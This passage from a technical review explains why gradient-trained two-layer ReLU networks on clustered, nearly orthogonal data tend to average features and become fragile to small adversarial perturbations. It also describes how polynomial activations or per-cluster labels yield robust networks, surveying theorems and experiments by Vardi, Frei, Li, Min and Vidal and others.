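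The simplest way to classify these inputs is to add up the centres, with a plus sign for positive clusters and a minus sign for negative ones, and divide by d. With the resulting weight vector w, the classifier outputs exactly the correct label, +1 or −1, on every input. The length of w is √(k/d) = 0.1, so by the formula for linear classifiers, the classifier's l2 robust radius is 1/0.1 = 10, or √(d/k).

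The perturbation that does this changes the input by only 1 along each centre. For a positive input, it lowers the value along each of the 50 positive centres and raises the value along each of the 50 negative centres. The input then has 99 along its own centre, −1 along the other 49 positive centres and +1 along the 50 negative ones. The classifier subtracts the sum over the negative centres from the sum over the positive ones, which gives (99 − 49) − 50 = 0. A ReLU network with two units, one summing the positive centres and the other summing the negative centres, reaches its boundary at the same distance.

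Frei and colleagues construct a much more robust network with one hidden unit per cluster. Each unit's weight vector is 4/d times its cluster's centre, its bias is −2, and its output is added if the cluster's label is positive and subtracted if it is negative. A unit's input, including the bias, is 4 − 2 = 2 on its own cluster and −2 on every other cluster, where it outputs zero. Each weight vector has length 0.04, so a perturbation must have length at least 50 to bring the active unit down to zero or to switch on another. The classification therefore cannot change under any perturbation shorter than 50. At 50 the network's output can reach zero, and reversing its sign takes a perturbation of length about 70.7.

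Both networks fit the data perfectly, but their parameter-space margins are very different. The table also includes a network with one unit per cluster and no biases. For a fair comparison, each network is scaled so that its correct-class output is 1, with the weights split between the two layers to minimize the parameter norm.

| Network | Sum of squared weights | Parameter-space margin | l2 distance to the boundary |
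|---|---|---|---|
| Two units, each summing one class's centres | 0.28 | 3.5 | 10 |
| One unit per cluster, no bias | 2 | 0.5 | 14 |
| One unit per cluster, with negative bias | 200 | 0.005 | 50 |

The less robust a network is, the larger its margin, and the most fragile network has about 700 times the margin of the most robust one. The robust network needs a larger parameter norm because of its biases. Since the inputs are long, a weight vector of length 0.01 is enough to produce an output of 1, but a bias must be about as large as the output itself. Yet the negative biases also keep each unit inactive on other clusters, which protects the network from many small changes that add up. Vardi and colleagues make a similar comparison of networks with and without biases to show that a larger margin can go with less robustness.

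The KKT conditions rule out the robust network as an endpoint of training, which the comparison alone does not do because a KKT point need not have the widest margin. The conditions require each hidden unit's weight vector to be a weighted sum of training inputs, Σ cᵢxᵢ, and its bias to be the sum of the same coefficients, Σ cᵢ. In the robust network, a unit's weight vector is 0.0004 times one centre, so its bias would have to be 0.0004, but it is −2. Gradient flow with the logistic or exponential loss therefore cannot converge to this network.

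### Nearly orthogonal training points

Vardi and colleagues proved that every KKT point is fragile, under conditions on the training set. The set has m inputs of length √d, and p is the largest absolute inner product between any two of them. The theorem requires m to be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), so it allows fewer inputs when they overlap more. Each class must also contain at least a fixed share of the examples. The theorem doesn't restrict the network's width or starting weights, provided that training reaches a low enough loss for the margin theorem to apply.

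A robust network exists under much weaker conditions. If no inner product between two different training inputs exceeds c·d in absolute value, for some constant c below 1, then a network with one unit per example classifies every training input correctly and has an l2 robust radius above (1 − c)√d/4.

But for every network at a KKT point, there is a single vector z, proportional to Σ yᵢxᵢ, that makes the network output the wrong sign when subtracted from any positive training example or added to any negative one. The length of z is at most of order √(d/m). If the inputs are exactly orthogonal and their number m grows in proportion to d, this bound stays constant while the robust network's radius grows as √d. If the inputs are random points on the sphere, the theorem covers up to about √d/log d of them, and at that limit the bound grows roughly as the fourth root of d.

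The proof first shows that every training example has a correct-class output of exactly 1. Suppose an example had a larger output. By the KKT conditions, its own coefficient would be zero, so its output would have to come from its slight overlap with other examples. That would require another example to have a very large coefficient. But such a large coefficient would push that example's output above 1 too, so its coefficient would have to be zero, which is a contradiction.

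Moving a positive example in the direction −z lowers the input to each unit that counts for the positive class, because the unit's weight vector is built from positive examples with plus signs and negative examples with minus signs. For units that count for the negative class, the signs are reversed and the input rises. Some of these units may start out inactive, but the KKT conditions limit how far below zero their inputs can be, so a short initial move brings them all to the point of switching on. After that, any further movement lowers the output. The output must fall fairly fast, because the same units have to produce −1 on all the negative examples and so need large weights along them.

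The worked example satisfies the theorem's conditions, with m = 100 and p = 0. For these values, the steps above show that a perturbation of length 20.2 brings the output of every KKT network, of any width, to zero or below. This length is twice the radius of the summed classifier because the proof ignores any decrease in the positive units' contribution. It is still less than half the distance that the hand-built network can withstand.

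Experiments suggest that the theorem's restriction on the number of examples is an artefact of the proof. The theorem covers only about √d examples, but Vardi and colleagues trained two-layer networks on up to d^1.5 random points with random labels, in 100 to 1,000 dimensions (about 31,600 points when d is 1,000). In every setting, one perturbation in the predicted direction, much shorter than √d, flipped all the examples whose output was within 10% of the smallest, and these made up at least 92% of the training set. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. The training was unusual, though, because they raised the learning rate by 10% every 100 steps until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, to get close to the theoretical limit. The random labels also gave the networks no pattern to generalise, so the experiments only test robustness on memorised points.

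### Clusters and new inputs

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers robustness only on training points, which matters less than robustness on new inputs. It also requires fewer examples than dimensions, and few useful datasets are that small. Even with exactly orthogonal inputs, it allows at most 1,024 examples in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Frei and colleagues removed both limitations by requiring the cluster centres, instead of the training points, to be nearly orthogonal.

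In their setting, each of k clusters has a centre of length √d and a fixed label, and an input is a centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, at most 1, in each coordinate. The clusters must satisfy

k · (p + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10

where p is now the largest absolute inner product between two centres. The training set needs at least k ln²d examples, about 8,500 in the worked example, which is enough to include every cluster. It can be far larger than d, although the proof breaks down if it grows faster than a certain super-polynomial function of d. With exponentially many examples, some would land near the centre of a cluster with the opposite label, which amounts to noise in the labels.

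Under these conditions, every KKT network classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, however many spare weights it has. The network with one unit per cluster is equally accurate on nearly all new inputs, and it withstands perturbations up to size √d/8. But if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of order √(d/k) in the direction of the summed centres changes every KKT network's answer on nearly all new inputs. The same implicit bias therefore both prevents harmful overfitting and causes fragility.

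The proof adds up the coefficients of the examples in each cluster and shows that these totals are of the same order for every cluster. It uses totals because examples from one cluster overlap heavily and some may exceed the margin, so it cannot assume that every training example has an output of exactly 1. Because the totals are similar, the positive units have large components along all the positive centres, and the negative units along all the negative ones. The output on a typical input stays below a fixed constant, but moving the input a distance s along the summed centres changes the output by at least a constant times s√(k/d). A perturbation of order √(d/k) is therefore enough to flip the output's sign.

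A classifier can be robust on these data despite their high dimension. When the noise is small, a nearest-neighbour rule classifies new inputs correctly and withstands perturbations of order √d. This rule gives each input the label of the closest training example and involves no gradient training.

The condition on the clusters is strict, however. With 10,000 dimensions and 100 exactly orthogonal centres, it holds only for σ up to about 0.0024, which puts inputs about a quarter of a unit from their cluster centres, themselves vectors of length 100. With σ = 1, the same number of clusters would need more than eight billion dimensions. Frei and colleagues were interested in how the quantities scale and didn't try to find the best constants. Fragility may well occur in lower dimensions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it there.

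### Why the perturbation is universal and transfers

A universal perturbation changes a network's prediction on many inputs, and a transferable one works on several separately trained networks. Researchers have observed both kinds in practice, as the theorems predict.

The worked example shows why the perturbation is universal. The perturbation reduces the sum of evidence for the correct class from 100 to 0, but only 1 unit of that reduction comes from the direction of the input's own cluster. The other 99 come from directions in which the input had no component. Almost none of the reduction depends on the input, so the same shift works for every positive input, and the opposite shift works for every negative one. These small changes in other directions don't affect the network with negative biases, so an attacker must either erase the feature that is present or add a large amount of another.

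The perturbation transfers between networks because it depends only on the cluster centres and their labels. Any two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow reaches on samples from these clusters is sensitive to it, regardless of width, starting weights or training sample. An attacker who knows the data distribution can compute the perturbation's direction without access to the network.

For the same reason, the averaging of shared features cannot explain attacks that fail to transfer, such as the small ones that Crawford and colleagues traced to quirks of a single network.

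### Feature averaging in finite time

The theorems of Vardi and Frei show that every possible endpoint in the limit of infinite training is fragile, but they do not identify the endpoint. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that if training starts from very small weights and the clusters are tight, a two-layer ReLU network ends up close to the two-unit network in the worked example, apart from an overall scale. Even if the network has thousands of hidden units, each would point along either the average of the positive centres or the average of the negative centres. Min and Vidal proved that this classifier's critical radius is 1/√k for centres of length 1, which corresponds to the radius of 10 calculated above at the scale of the worked example.

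Li and colleagues call this tendency feature averaging and prove that it occurs with ordinary gradient descent on the logistic loss. They assume exactly orthogonal cluster centres of length √d, noise with σ = 1, and classes with similar numbers of clusters. The number of hidden units is proportional to k. Training changes only the first layer, with half the output weights fixed at a positive value and the other half at its negative. The theorem also requires a dimension of at least order k¹⁰, at least order k⁷ training examples, a learning rate η of at most order 1/d², and random initial weights with variance of at most order η/k⁵.

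After a number of steps T between order 1/η and roughly e^√k, the weight vector of every positive unit is close to

λ(T) · Σ μⱼ/‖μⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over the centres μⱼ of all positive clusters and λ(T) is a common scale that grows about as log(ηT). The negative units have the same form with the negative centres, and all the biases stay small. The network classifies nearly every new input correctly. Under perturbations of order √(d/k), it gets nearly every one wrong.

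The proof shows that the hidden units never specialise in individual clusters. The starting weights are so small that the first update outweighs them, and from then on each training example activates all the units of its own class. Each example therefore changes the weights of all those units in the same direction by the same amount, so a unit's slight initial preference for one cluster doesn't grow.

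The clusters also keep nearly equal weight within each unit, because examples with a smaller correct-class output have a larger loss gradient. A cluster that falls behind therefore gets larger updates until it catches up, which keeps the outputs on all the training examples close together throughout the period that the theorem covers. Li and colleagues prove together, by induction, that the units stay active and the outputs stay balanced, since the proof of each property depends on the other.

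This result settles the conjecture for ReLU networks, though in a somewhat different setting from the original. Min and Vidal let training change both layers and assumed tight clusters, while Li and colleagues fixed the second layer and allowed noise vectors about as long as the cluster centres. Min and Vidal (2025) credit Li and colleagues with the proof in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (GMMs are Gaussian mixture models, the clustered data used here). The second half of the conjecture concerns networks with a different activation function, which can learn the clusters separately.

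### What the hidden units learn in experiments

Li and colleagues tested the prediction by measuring the cosine of the angle between each unit's weights and each cluster centre. A unit that averages five orthogonal centres has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each of them. A unit that specialises in one centre has a cosine of 1 with that centre and 0 with the rest.

The synthetic dataset had ten clusters, five per class, in 3,072 dimensions. The network had ten hidden units and trained for 100 steps on 1,000 examples. In the published heat maps, each positive unit has nearly equal cosines with all five positive centres, and these are clearly higher than its cosines with the negative centres. The negative units show the reverse pattern. Feature averaging predicts this result, which appeared even though the experiment was far outside the range of the theorem. Ignoring constant factors,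 the theorem's conditions would require ten billion dimensions and ten million examples.

The second experiment used CIFAR-10, with the first five classes merged into one class and the other five into another. Li and colleagues took a ResNet-18, a convolutional network already trained on CIFAR-10, and replaced its final layer with a two-layer ReLU network like the one in their theorem. They trained only this new network, which had 30 hidden units. They defined the "centre" of each original class as the average output of the ResNet's last hidden layer over that class's images. The hidden units again aligned about equally with all five classes that shared their label.

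This support is limited because the new layers received the output of a ResNet already trained on CIFAR-10, and trained classifiers tend to gather each class around its own point in the last hidden layer. The experiment shows that two new layers average features when their input is already clustered. It doesn't show that a network trained from pixels on two merged classes would form the same features and then average them. The alignment alone also doesn't show how much of the vulnerability to changes in pixels comes from these layers.

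Further synthetic experiments varied one condition at a time. Averaging persisted when the training set grew to 50,000 examples, when the centres differed in length by a factor of more than two, and when the noise was half or twice as strong relative to the centres. The test of near-orthogonality was narrow because the largest cosine between two centres was 0.009, and the theorem of Frei and colleagues already allows cosines of almost 0.01 for ten clusters without noise.

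Li and colleagues also concluded from these tests that averaging requires a small learning rate and small starting weights. Their baseline starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.00001, and the largest they tried was 0.001. Common initialisation schemes for a layer with 3,072 inputs use about 0.01 to 0.03. The synthetic results may therefore be weak evidence about networks with ordinary starting weights.

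Adversarial training of a wider network on the synthetic data made its units partly specialise and raised its robustness considerably. So gradient descent can move towards separate features on these data when the objective rewards it. Training with cluster labels instead of the two class labels has a similar effect.

### How far the proofs reach

The later papers removed several restrictions, but sometimes at the cost of new ones.

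| | Vardi and colleagues | Frei and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Nearly orthogonal points | Nearly orthogonal clusters | Exactly orthogonal clusters |
| Fragile on | Training inputs | New inputs | New inputs |
| Number of examples | At most about d/3 | Can far exceed d | At least order k⁷ |
| Training time | Infinite | Infinite | Finite |
| Starting weights | Any that lead to a low loss | Any that lead to a low loss | Very small |
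| Trained layers | Both | Both | First only |

None of these theorems covers both ordinary starting weights and a practical training time. Convergence can be so slow that the limit poorly describes the network after any realistic number of steps. In the two-point example of Smorodinsky and colleagues, convergence is extremely slow, and the network is less robust during training than at the limit. For the clustered data of Frei and colleagues, a network stopped early might be more or less robust than the limit. Li and colleagues show that such a network is already fragile, but only for tiny starting weights.

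All the proofs concern two-layer networks. The best evidence about deeper ones is an experiment by Min and Vidal with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 200 hidden units, a four-layer network, and a network with smooth, S-shaped tanh units. None of the three became robust. But the two-layer network had no biases, and the robust networks that Vardi and Frei construct depend on them. The experiment therefore confirms that ordinary training gives fragile networks on such data, but it doesn't show that a more robust network with the same architecture exists.

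A more basic restriction is that the data are linearly separable. Frei and colleagues allow so few clusters that a single flat boundary, set by the summed centres, classifies almost every input correctly. A network with averaged units uses essentially this boundary. Training thus produces a nearly linear rule even though a more complicated one would be more robust, which resembles the broader tendency called simplicity bias. If no flat boundary fitted the data, the averaged network could not fit them either, and training would have to find a different solution. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their result still holds with many more clusters, where the data are no longer linearly separable.

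The proof of fragility also requires inputs to be much closer to orthogonal than the proof that a robust network exists. A network with one unit per training example can be robust even when the inputs overlap substantially. With cosines of up to 0.5, for example, its robust radius is still above √d/8. Natural images overlap heavily because they share backgrounds, lighting and large areas of similar colour. For such data, a network that is robust on the training set could exist, but none of the theorems establishes which network gradient descent would choose.

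The theorems cover only perturbations measured in the l2 norm. In the worked example, robustness to l-infinity attacks depends on how the centres are spread over the coordinates. If each centre has a single non-zero coordinate, equal to 100, the l-infinity radius is 1 for the summed classifier and 50 for the network with one unit per cluster and negative biases. If every coordinate of every centre is +1 or −1 in no regular pattern, the radii are about 0.13 and 0.5. The summed classifier is more fragile in both cases, but the ratio between the radii falls from 50 to about 4.

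*Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the convergence theorem from gradient flow to steepest descent in any norm, for deep homogeneous networks. But the fragility proofs rely on each hidden unit's weights being a weighted sum of training inputs, which follows from the KKT conditions for the l2 norm. The conditions differ for other norms, so a new argument is needed. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether some other optimiser is biased towards robust networks.

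Even where the mechanism operates, its strength depends on how many features the network averages. With exactly orthogonal centres, the largest radius any classifier can have is √(k/2) times that of the averaged classifier. That is a factor of 7 for the worked example's 100 clusters but only 2.2 for ten, the number used in both alignment experiments. The attack that Li and colleagues construct in their proof is longer than the averaged classifier's radius. Its length is 4√(d/k) for equal classes, so it is shorter than the largest possible radius only when there are more than 32 clusters.

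Li and colleagues argue that feature averaging is one of the main causes of fragility in deep networks. For that to be true, real networks would have to combine many more features than there are classes. They conjecture that networks do this in a more complicated, nonlinear way, merging many small, meaningful parts of an image into one fragile feature. Their experiments do not count these parts, and without a count the theory cannot predict how much robustness an image classifier should lose.

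## Can the same bias lead to a robust network?

Gradient descent can produce networks that are about as robust as any classifier can be, without adversarial training, even on the same kind of clustered data where it provably produces fragile ReLU networks. It is enough to change the activation function in the hidden units or to use labels that identify each input's cluster instead of only its class. Both changes test the hypothesis that ReLU networks are fragile because training averages features. If that is right, robustness should rise when averaging becomes a worse way to fit the data.

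### An activation that penalises averaging

In 2024 Min and Vidal replaced the ReLU with a polynomial ReLU, or pReLU. A pReLU unit with weight vector w outputs

max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

where p is at least 1, and p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU. If the input has length 1 and makes an angle φ of less than 90° with w, then w·x = ‖w‖ cos φ, and the output equals

(w·x) · (cos φ)^(p−1).

This is the ReLU output multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the angle widens. Dividing by ‖w‖^(p−1) keeps the output proportional to the length of w, as it is for a ReLU.

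The earlier example has 100 orthogonal cluster centres, 50 per class, which we now rescale to length 1 as in Min and Vidal's papers. A unit that points along the average of the 50 positive centres has a cosine of 1/√50, or 0.14, with each of them. With p = 3 the extra factor is 1/50, so its output is 98% smaller than with ReLU. A unit that points along a single centre keeps its full ReLU output on that cluster.

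This penalty reverses the comparison of parameter norms. For each design, the table gives the smallest sum of squared weights, over both layers, that can produce a correct-class output of 1 on all 50 clusters of one class.

| Activation | One unit averaging 50 centres | One unit per centre |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 14 | 100 |
| pReLU with p = 3 | 707 | 100 |

For m clusters, the averaged design needs weights of total size 2m^(p/2) and the separate design needs 2m, so the two are equal at p = 2. Gradient flow's bias toward small weights therefore favours averaging when p < 2 and separate units when p > 2.

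The same threshold appears at the start of training. Min and Vidal trained on the exact cluster centres and analysed how a unit's direction changes while all the weights are still tiny. A positive unit turns towards a weighted sum of the positive centres that activate it and away from the negative ones. Each centre's weight is proportional to (cos φ)^(p−1), where φ is the angle between the centre and the unit. With p = 1, all the active centres have equal weight, so the unit turns towards their average. With p = 3, a centre at cosine 0.2 has four times the weight of a centre at cosine 0.1, so a small initial difference grows until the unit points at one centre. With p = 2, the weights are proportional to the cosines, so the ratios between the unit's cosines with the active positive centres do not change.

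### How robust the separate units are

Separate ReLU units alone, without biases, raise the l2 robust radius only from 0.10 to 0.14 at this scale. The pReLU also helps after training because raising small activations to a power suppresses them, as the negative biases do in the robust ReLU network of Frei and colleagues. The perturbation that defeats the averaged network changes the input by only 0.01 along each centre. With separate ReLU units, this lowers the output from 1 to 0.99 − 50 × 0.01 = 0.49. With p = 3, the output falls only to 0.99³ − 50 × 0.01³, or about 0.97.

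Once p is at least 2, the best attack moves the input halfway to a single centre of the opposite class, a distance of √2/2 (about 0.71), and spreading the perturbation over many centres gives the attacker no advantage. Min and Vidal proved that this distance is the critical radius for separate pReLU units when the noise is small, however many clusters there are. The averaged ReLU network's radius is instead 1/√k, which is 0.32 for ten clusters and 0.10 for a hundred.

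This matches the upper limit that the midpoint between two centres sets for noise-free clusters. A year later, Min and Vidal extended the limit to noisy data by showing that, if the two classes have equally many clusters, perturbations of length √2/2 can defeat any classifier on at least half of all inputs. The most accurate classifier for these data in effect picks the nearest cluster centre. They showed that it comes arbitrarily close to this limit as the noise shrinks or the dimension grows, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict for this distribution.

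### What is proved about training

The 2024 paper proved these radii for classifiers defined by explicit formulas. It conjectured that training finds these classifiers, and supported the conjecture with an analysis of early training and with simulations. In a simulation with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions and networks of 2,000 hidden units, ReLU units aligned with the two class averages, while pReLU units with p = 3 aligned with individual cluster centres, and every centre had at least one unit aligned with it. With 20 clusters, the ReLU network became more fragile and the pReLU network stayed robust, as the two formulas predict.

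Min and Vidal proved the pReLU half of the conjecture in 2025, for every p above 2. The data are a Gaussian mixture whose centres have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, and typical noise vectors have length α. Under gradient flow, each unit first turns towards the centre it started closest to, while its weights stay tiny. The weights then grow until the units assigned to each cluster together produce an output close to 1. The trained network withstands almost any perturbation shorter than √2/2, with a shortfall that vanishes as α shrinks.

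The theorem has demanding conditions. It requires the squared loss, equal numbers of examples from each cluster, and a limited window of training time. Every unit must start clearly closer to one centre of its own class than to the others, and every centre must have such a unit. Random starting weights fail this condition in high dimensions because they are nearly orthogonal to all the centres. The starting weights must also be of order α^(8k), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about 10⁻⁸⁰ for α = 0.1 and k = 10 clusters.

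These restrictions seem to come mostly from the method of proof. In a simulation with ten clusters, α = 0.1 and a starting scale of 10⁻⁷, Min and Vidal found that random starting directions led to the same robust classifier within 600 steps. Randomly started units took longer to align with a cluster centre than units nudged towards one beforehand.

### The same functions with different robustness

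A new activation changes both which functions a network can represent and which of them training selects, so a gain in robustness could come from either. In one experiment, Min and Vidal separate the two explanations by comparing the pReLU with a plain cubed ReLU, max(0, w·x)³, which omits the division by ‖w‖². The two networks can represent exactly the same functions, because rescaling a unit's output weight makes up for the missing division.

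They trained both networks on 20,000 examples from 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions until each classified the training set perfectly. The pReLU network was about as robust as the best possible classifier, while the plain cubed network was not robust. Since the data and the available functions were the same, the difference must come from which function training reached. This is direct evidence that implicit bias can determine robustness, though only on synthetic data.

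The parameter norms may explain the difference. For 50 clusters, the plain cubed ReLU needs a squared parameter norm of about 33 with one averaged unit and 88 with separate units, so averaging again needs the smaller norm. The plain cubed ReLU's output grows with the cube of the weight vector's length, so a slightly longer vector can compensate for poor alignment. An averaged cubed network is exactly as fragile as an averaged ReLU network, because cubing both class sums doesn't change which is larger.

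The starting weights matter too. The pReLU network reached the robust solution when its starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, but not when it was 0.5. Min and Vidal link this failure to a result by Odelia Melamed and colleagues about data that lie near a low-dimensional subspace. The 20 centres span only 20 of the 2,000 dimensions. Training hardly changes the weights in the remaining directions, so large random values remain there and an attacker can exploit them. Common initialisation schemes are much closer to 0.01 than to 0.5.

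### The activation on real images

Min and Vidal tested pReLU networks on real data by training them to tell odd from even MNIST digits. The task resembles the setting studied in the theory because each class combines five digits. They subtracted the average image from every input, rescaled the results to equal length, and trained networks with 500 hidden units using Adam and ordinary starting weights. Robustness to l-infinity attacks rose with p, and clean accuracy was slightly higher for p above 1 than for the ReLU.

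However, the hidden units did not learn individual digits. Min and Vidal measured the stable rank of the hidden activations, which is roughly the number of independent patterns they contain, and found that it was much higher with larger p. They conjecture that this greater variety explains the robustness, but variety is a looser property than having one unit per cluster.

They also trained networks to classify all ten digits, so that each class contained only one labelled group. The robust accuracies are averages over five runs.

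| Attack on ten-digit MNIST | ReLU | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| l-infinity, size 0.1 | 4.0% | 34.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |
| l2, size 1 | 30.1% | 64.0% | 72.6% | 77.5% |
| l2, size 2 | 0.7% | 10.1% | 16.5% | 23.9% |
| l1, size 10 | 9.8% | 29.4% | 35.4% | 40.2% |

These gains are large and come with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but they don't fit the proposed explanation well. The theory predicts a benefit when each class contains several clusters, and a change between p = 1 and p above 2. Here the gain appeared without labelled subgroups, and much of it was already present at p = 2. Each digit may contain its own clusters, such as different ways of writing a 7. But the pReLU also suppresses weak activations whatever the units have learned, and that alone could raise robustness. It also makes the gradients of weak activations very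 small, which can hamper gradient-based attacks, so an attack that doesn't use gradients would be a useful check.

Min and Vidal also ran an experiment on Caltech256, a collection of object photographs in 256 categories. They used a ResNet-152 already trained on ImageNet to convert each photograph into features, which clustered by category. They then grouped the categories into ten larger classes of unrelated categories and trained pReLU networks on the features. Accuracy and robustness both rose with p. This experiment is closer to the theoretical setting because each class contains about 25 known clusters, but the ResNet had already formed those clusters.

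### Labels for individual clusters

Li and colleagues kept the ReLU but changed the labels, so that each training example in their theorem is labeled with its cluster. The network has a small group of hidden units for each cluster and averages their outputs to get the cluster's score. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To classify an input as positive or negative, the network compares the total probability of the positive clusters with that of the negative clusters.

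Under nearly the same assumptions as in the proof of feature averaging, gradient descent now makes every unit in a group point along its own cluster's centre. For centres of length √d, the resulting classifier withstands perturbations of order √d instead of √(d/k), and order √d is the best possible. The guarantee starts later in training, after order k⁸/η steps instead of 1/η, where η is the learning rate.

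Cluster labels change the direction of the updates. With two labels, an example from one positive cluster raises the output of every positive unit it activates. With cluster labels, it raises its own cluster's score and lowers the scores of all other clusters, including those in the same class. Units assigned to different clusters therefore learn different directions.

The network has no biases, so the softmax has to suppress small scores. In the example with 100 clusters, suppose each cluster's score is λ = 10 at its own centre. After the perturbation that defeats the averaged network, the correct cluster still scores 9.9, while each of the 50 opposing clusters scores 0.1. After exponentiation, the correct cluster contributes about 20,000 and the opposing clusters contribute 55 in total. With λ = 1, the class totals would be nearly equal, at 51.7 and 50.5. The weights must therefore grow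 with the number of clusters, and Li and colleagues prove that λ reaches at least order log k.

More detailed labels do not guarantee a robust network. Li and colleagues construct another network that predicts every cluster label almost perfectly but is vulnerable to perturbations of order √(d/k). Each of its units adds its own cluster's centre to the sum of all the centres in its class. In the 100-cluster example, with centres of length 100, the correct cluster's score is twice that of any other cluster in its class. But a perturbation of length 20 is enough to change the predicted class, compared with about 70 when each cluster has its own unit.

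Both the robust and the fragile network fit the cluster labels, and gradient descent reaches the robust one. A preference for small weights again agrees with the theorem, because the fragile network's hidden units need 53 times the sum of squared weights to produce the same gap between the correct score and the highest incorrect one. The bias that produces averaged units under two labels therefore discourages them under cluster labels.

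### Two labels or ten

To test this on images, Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks from scratch on each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. One learned two labels (odd or even for MNIST, the first or last five classes for CIFAR-10), and the other learned all ten. To compare them on the two-label task, Li and colleagues added the ten-label network's scores for the five labels in one group and subtracted its scores for the five in the other. Under l2 attacks of increasing size, the ten-label network had higher robust accuracy than the two-label network on both datasets.

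The result is in the predicted direction, but they added the raw scores, leaving out the softmax that suppresses small scores in the theorem's proof. For ten clusters with centres of length 1, the averaged network has a radius of 0.32. The theoretical network with separate units has a radius of only 0.41 if its raw scores are summed, but close to 0.71 with the softmax and large enough weights. The theory therefore predicts a modest gain for the comparison they ran. It predicts a much larger gain with the softmax, but they did not report that comparison.

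Having more labels could also improve robustness for other reasons. Ten equally common labels provide 3.3 bits of information per image instead of 1, which may help a network learn better features in general. The CIFAR-10 split also separates cats from dogs and cars from trucks, but groups cats with aeroplanes. A network that has learned to recognise cats may handle this odd task better than one that has learned only the split. A useful control would divide each class into five random groups, giving the network ten labels but no information about real subgroups. Comparing networks with equal clean accuracy would also help.

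Learning ten labels is clearly not enough to make an image classifier robust, since the ordinary ResNet-50 that Crawford and colleagues attacked had learned all ten CIFAR-10 labels and was still very fragile. If feature averaging causes this fragility, the averaged features must be finer than whole classes. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that labelling the parts of objects makes recognition systems substantially more robust. This fits their account, but part labels also add information that ordinary training lacks.

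### How long it takes to reach the robust solution

A bias towards a robust network is useful only if training gets close to that network in a practical number of steps. The two-point example of Smorodinsky and colleagues shows how this can fail. Their network outputs

max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂)

and its best boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both points. Once each unit responds only to its own point, the boundary is at

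(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

Each step of gradient descent changes a unit's weight and its bias by equal amounts. The numerator therefore settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights and is nonzero for almost every start, so the boundary can approach 0 only if the denominator grows. With the exponential loss, the gradient shrinks exponentially as the outputs rise. The denominator therefore grows as ln(t) after t steps, and the gap between the radius and its best value shrinks only as 1/ln(t).

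Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 trials with a common random initialisation, and the network learned to classify both points in 2,368 of them. In about a tenth of these successful trials, the numerator settled at 1 or more. The denominator must then reach about 100 to bring the boundary within 0.01 of its best position, which would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps at their learning rate.

But a gap of 0.01 reduces the radius by only 1%. By their formula, the numerator ends below 0.38 in half of the successful trials. The denominator is at least 10 after about 440,000 steps, so a typical trial has at least 96% of the best radius. They also proved a lower bound on the gap for a particular range of starting weights, but that bound is only about 0.024 at the earliest step it covers and shrinks after that. The theorem shows that training practically never reaches the optimum, but most networks in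 this example still come close to it.

Training can also make a network less robust for a long time, even when it eventually converges to the most robust solution. With biases that start at zero, a network that classifies both points correctly has its boundary at exactly 0 before training. If the starting weights are unequal, training then moves the boundary away from 0, and it returns very slowly.

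Smorodinsky and colleagues expect larger networks to be at least as slow, since a large network can contain such a pair of units, but this is unproved. The rate also depends on the loss. In the pReLU theorem, the squared loss gives the outputs a finite target, so the weights stop growing and the network approaches the robust classifier quickly. Most classifiers use losses with exponential tails. For these losses, Min and Vidal's proof covers only the early phase of training, when the units' directions are set. Other researchers have shown that, for linear classifiers, taking larger steps when the loss is low speeds up convergence to the widest margin. But in a ReLU network, steps that are too large can switch units off permanently.

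### Whether real data have the necessary clusters

All the proofs that training on clustered data produces a robust network assume that each class consists of compact groups whose centres are at right angles to one another. Raw images overlap too heavily for this, but subtracting the average image removes some of the overlap. Min and Vidal found that, after this subtraction, two MNIST images of the same digit usually have a large positive cosine, while images of different digits have a small or negative one. They still concluded that MNIST, which is far simpler than photographs, doesn't satisfy their assumptions.

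Networks might still average features that overlap too much. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (Simsek, 2025) studies a related regression problem in which the correct output depends on the input only through k hidden directions. When every pair of directions has the same cosine β, there is a sharp threshold for β of the form c/(c + k). Below it, the solution that averages the directions is a saddle point, which training can escape. Above it, that solution is a minimum, where training can get stuck. The threshold falls as k grows, so with more directions, less overlap is enough to make averaging a minimum. The result does not concern classification or robustness, but it suggests that near-orthogonality affects what networks learn and does not just make the proofs easier.

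Clusters are easier to find in the features of pretrained networks. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*. Their classifier uses an encoder to convert each image to features, fits one Gaussian to each class, and picks the class whose Gaussian fits the image best. They derived a formula for the l2 radius within which the prediction cannot change. They also proved that if the features differ from a true Gaussian mixture by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between distributions) of ε, the certified accuracy falls by at most √(ε/2), so even an ε of 0.02 allows a loss of ten percentage points.

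On CIFAR-10, this classifier had 90.1% clean accuracy and 78.2% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5, compared with 60.2% certified accuracy for the best of four earlier methods. At a radius of 1.0, its lead was only one point, 40.5% against 39.5%. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 was 45.7%, well below the 67.0% of a much slower method based on diffusion models. The certified radii depend on an estimate of how quickly the features change as the pixels change. If the estimate is too low for an image, its certified radius is too large.

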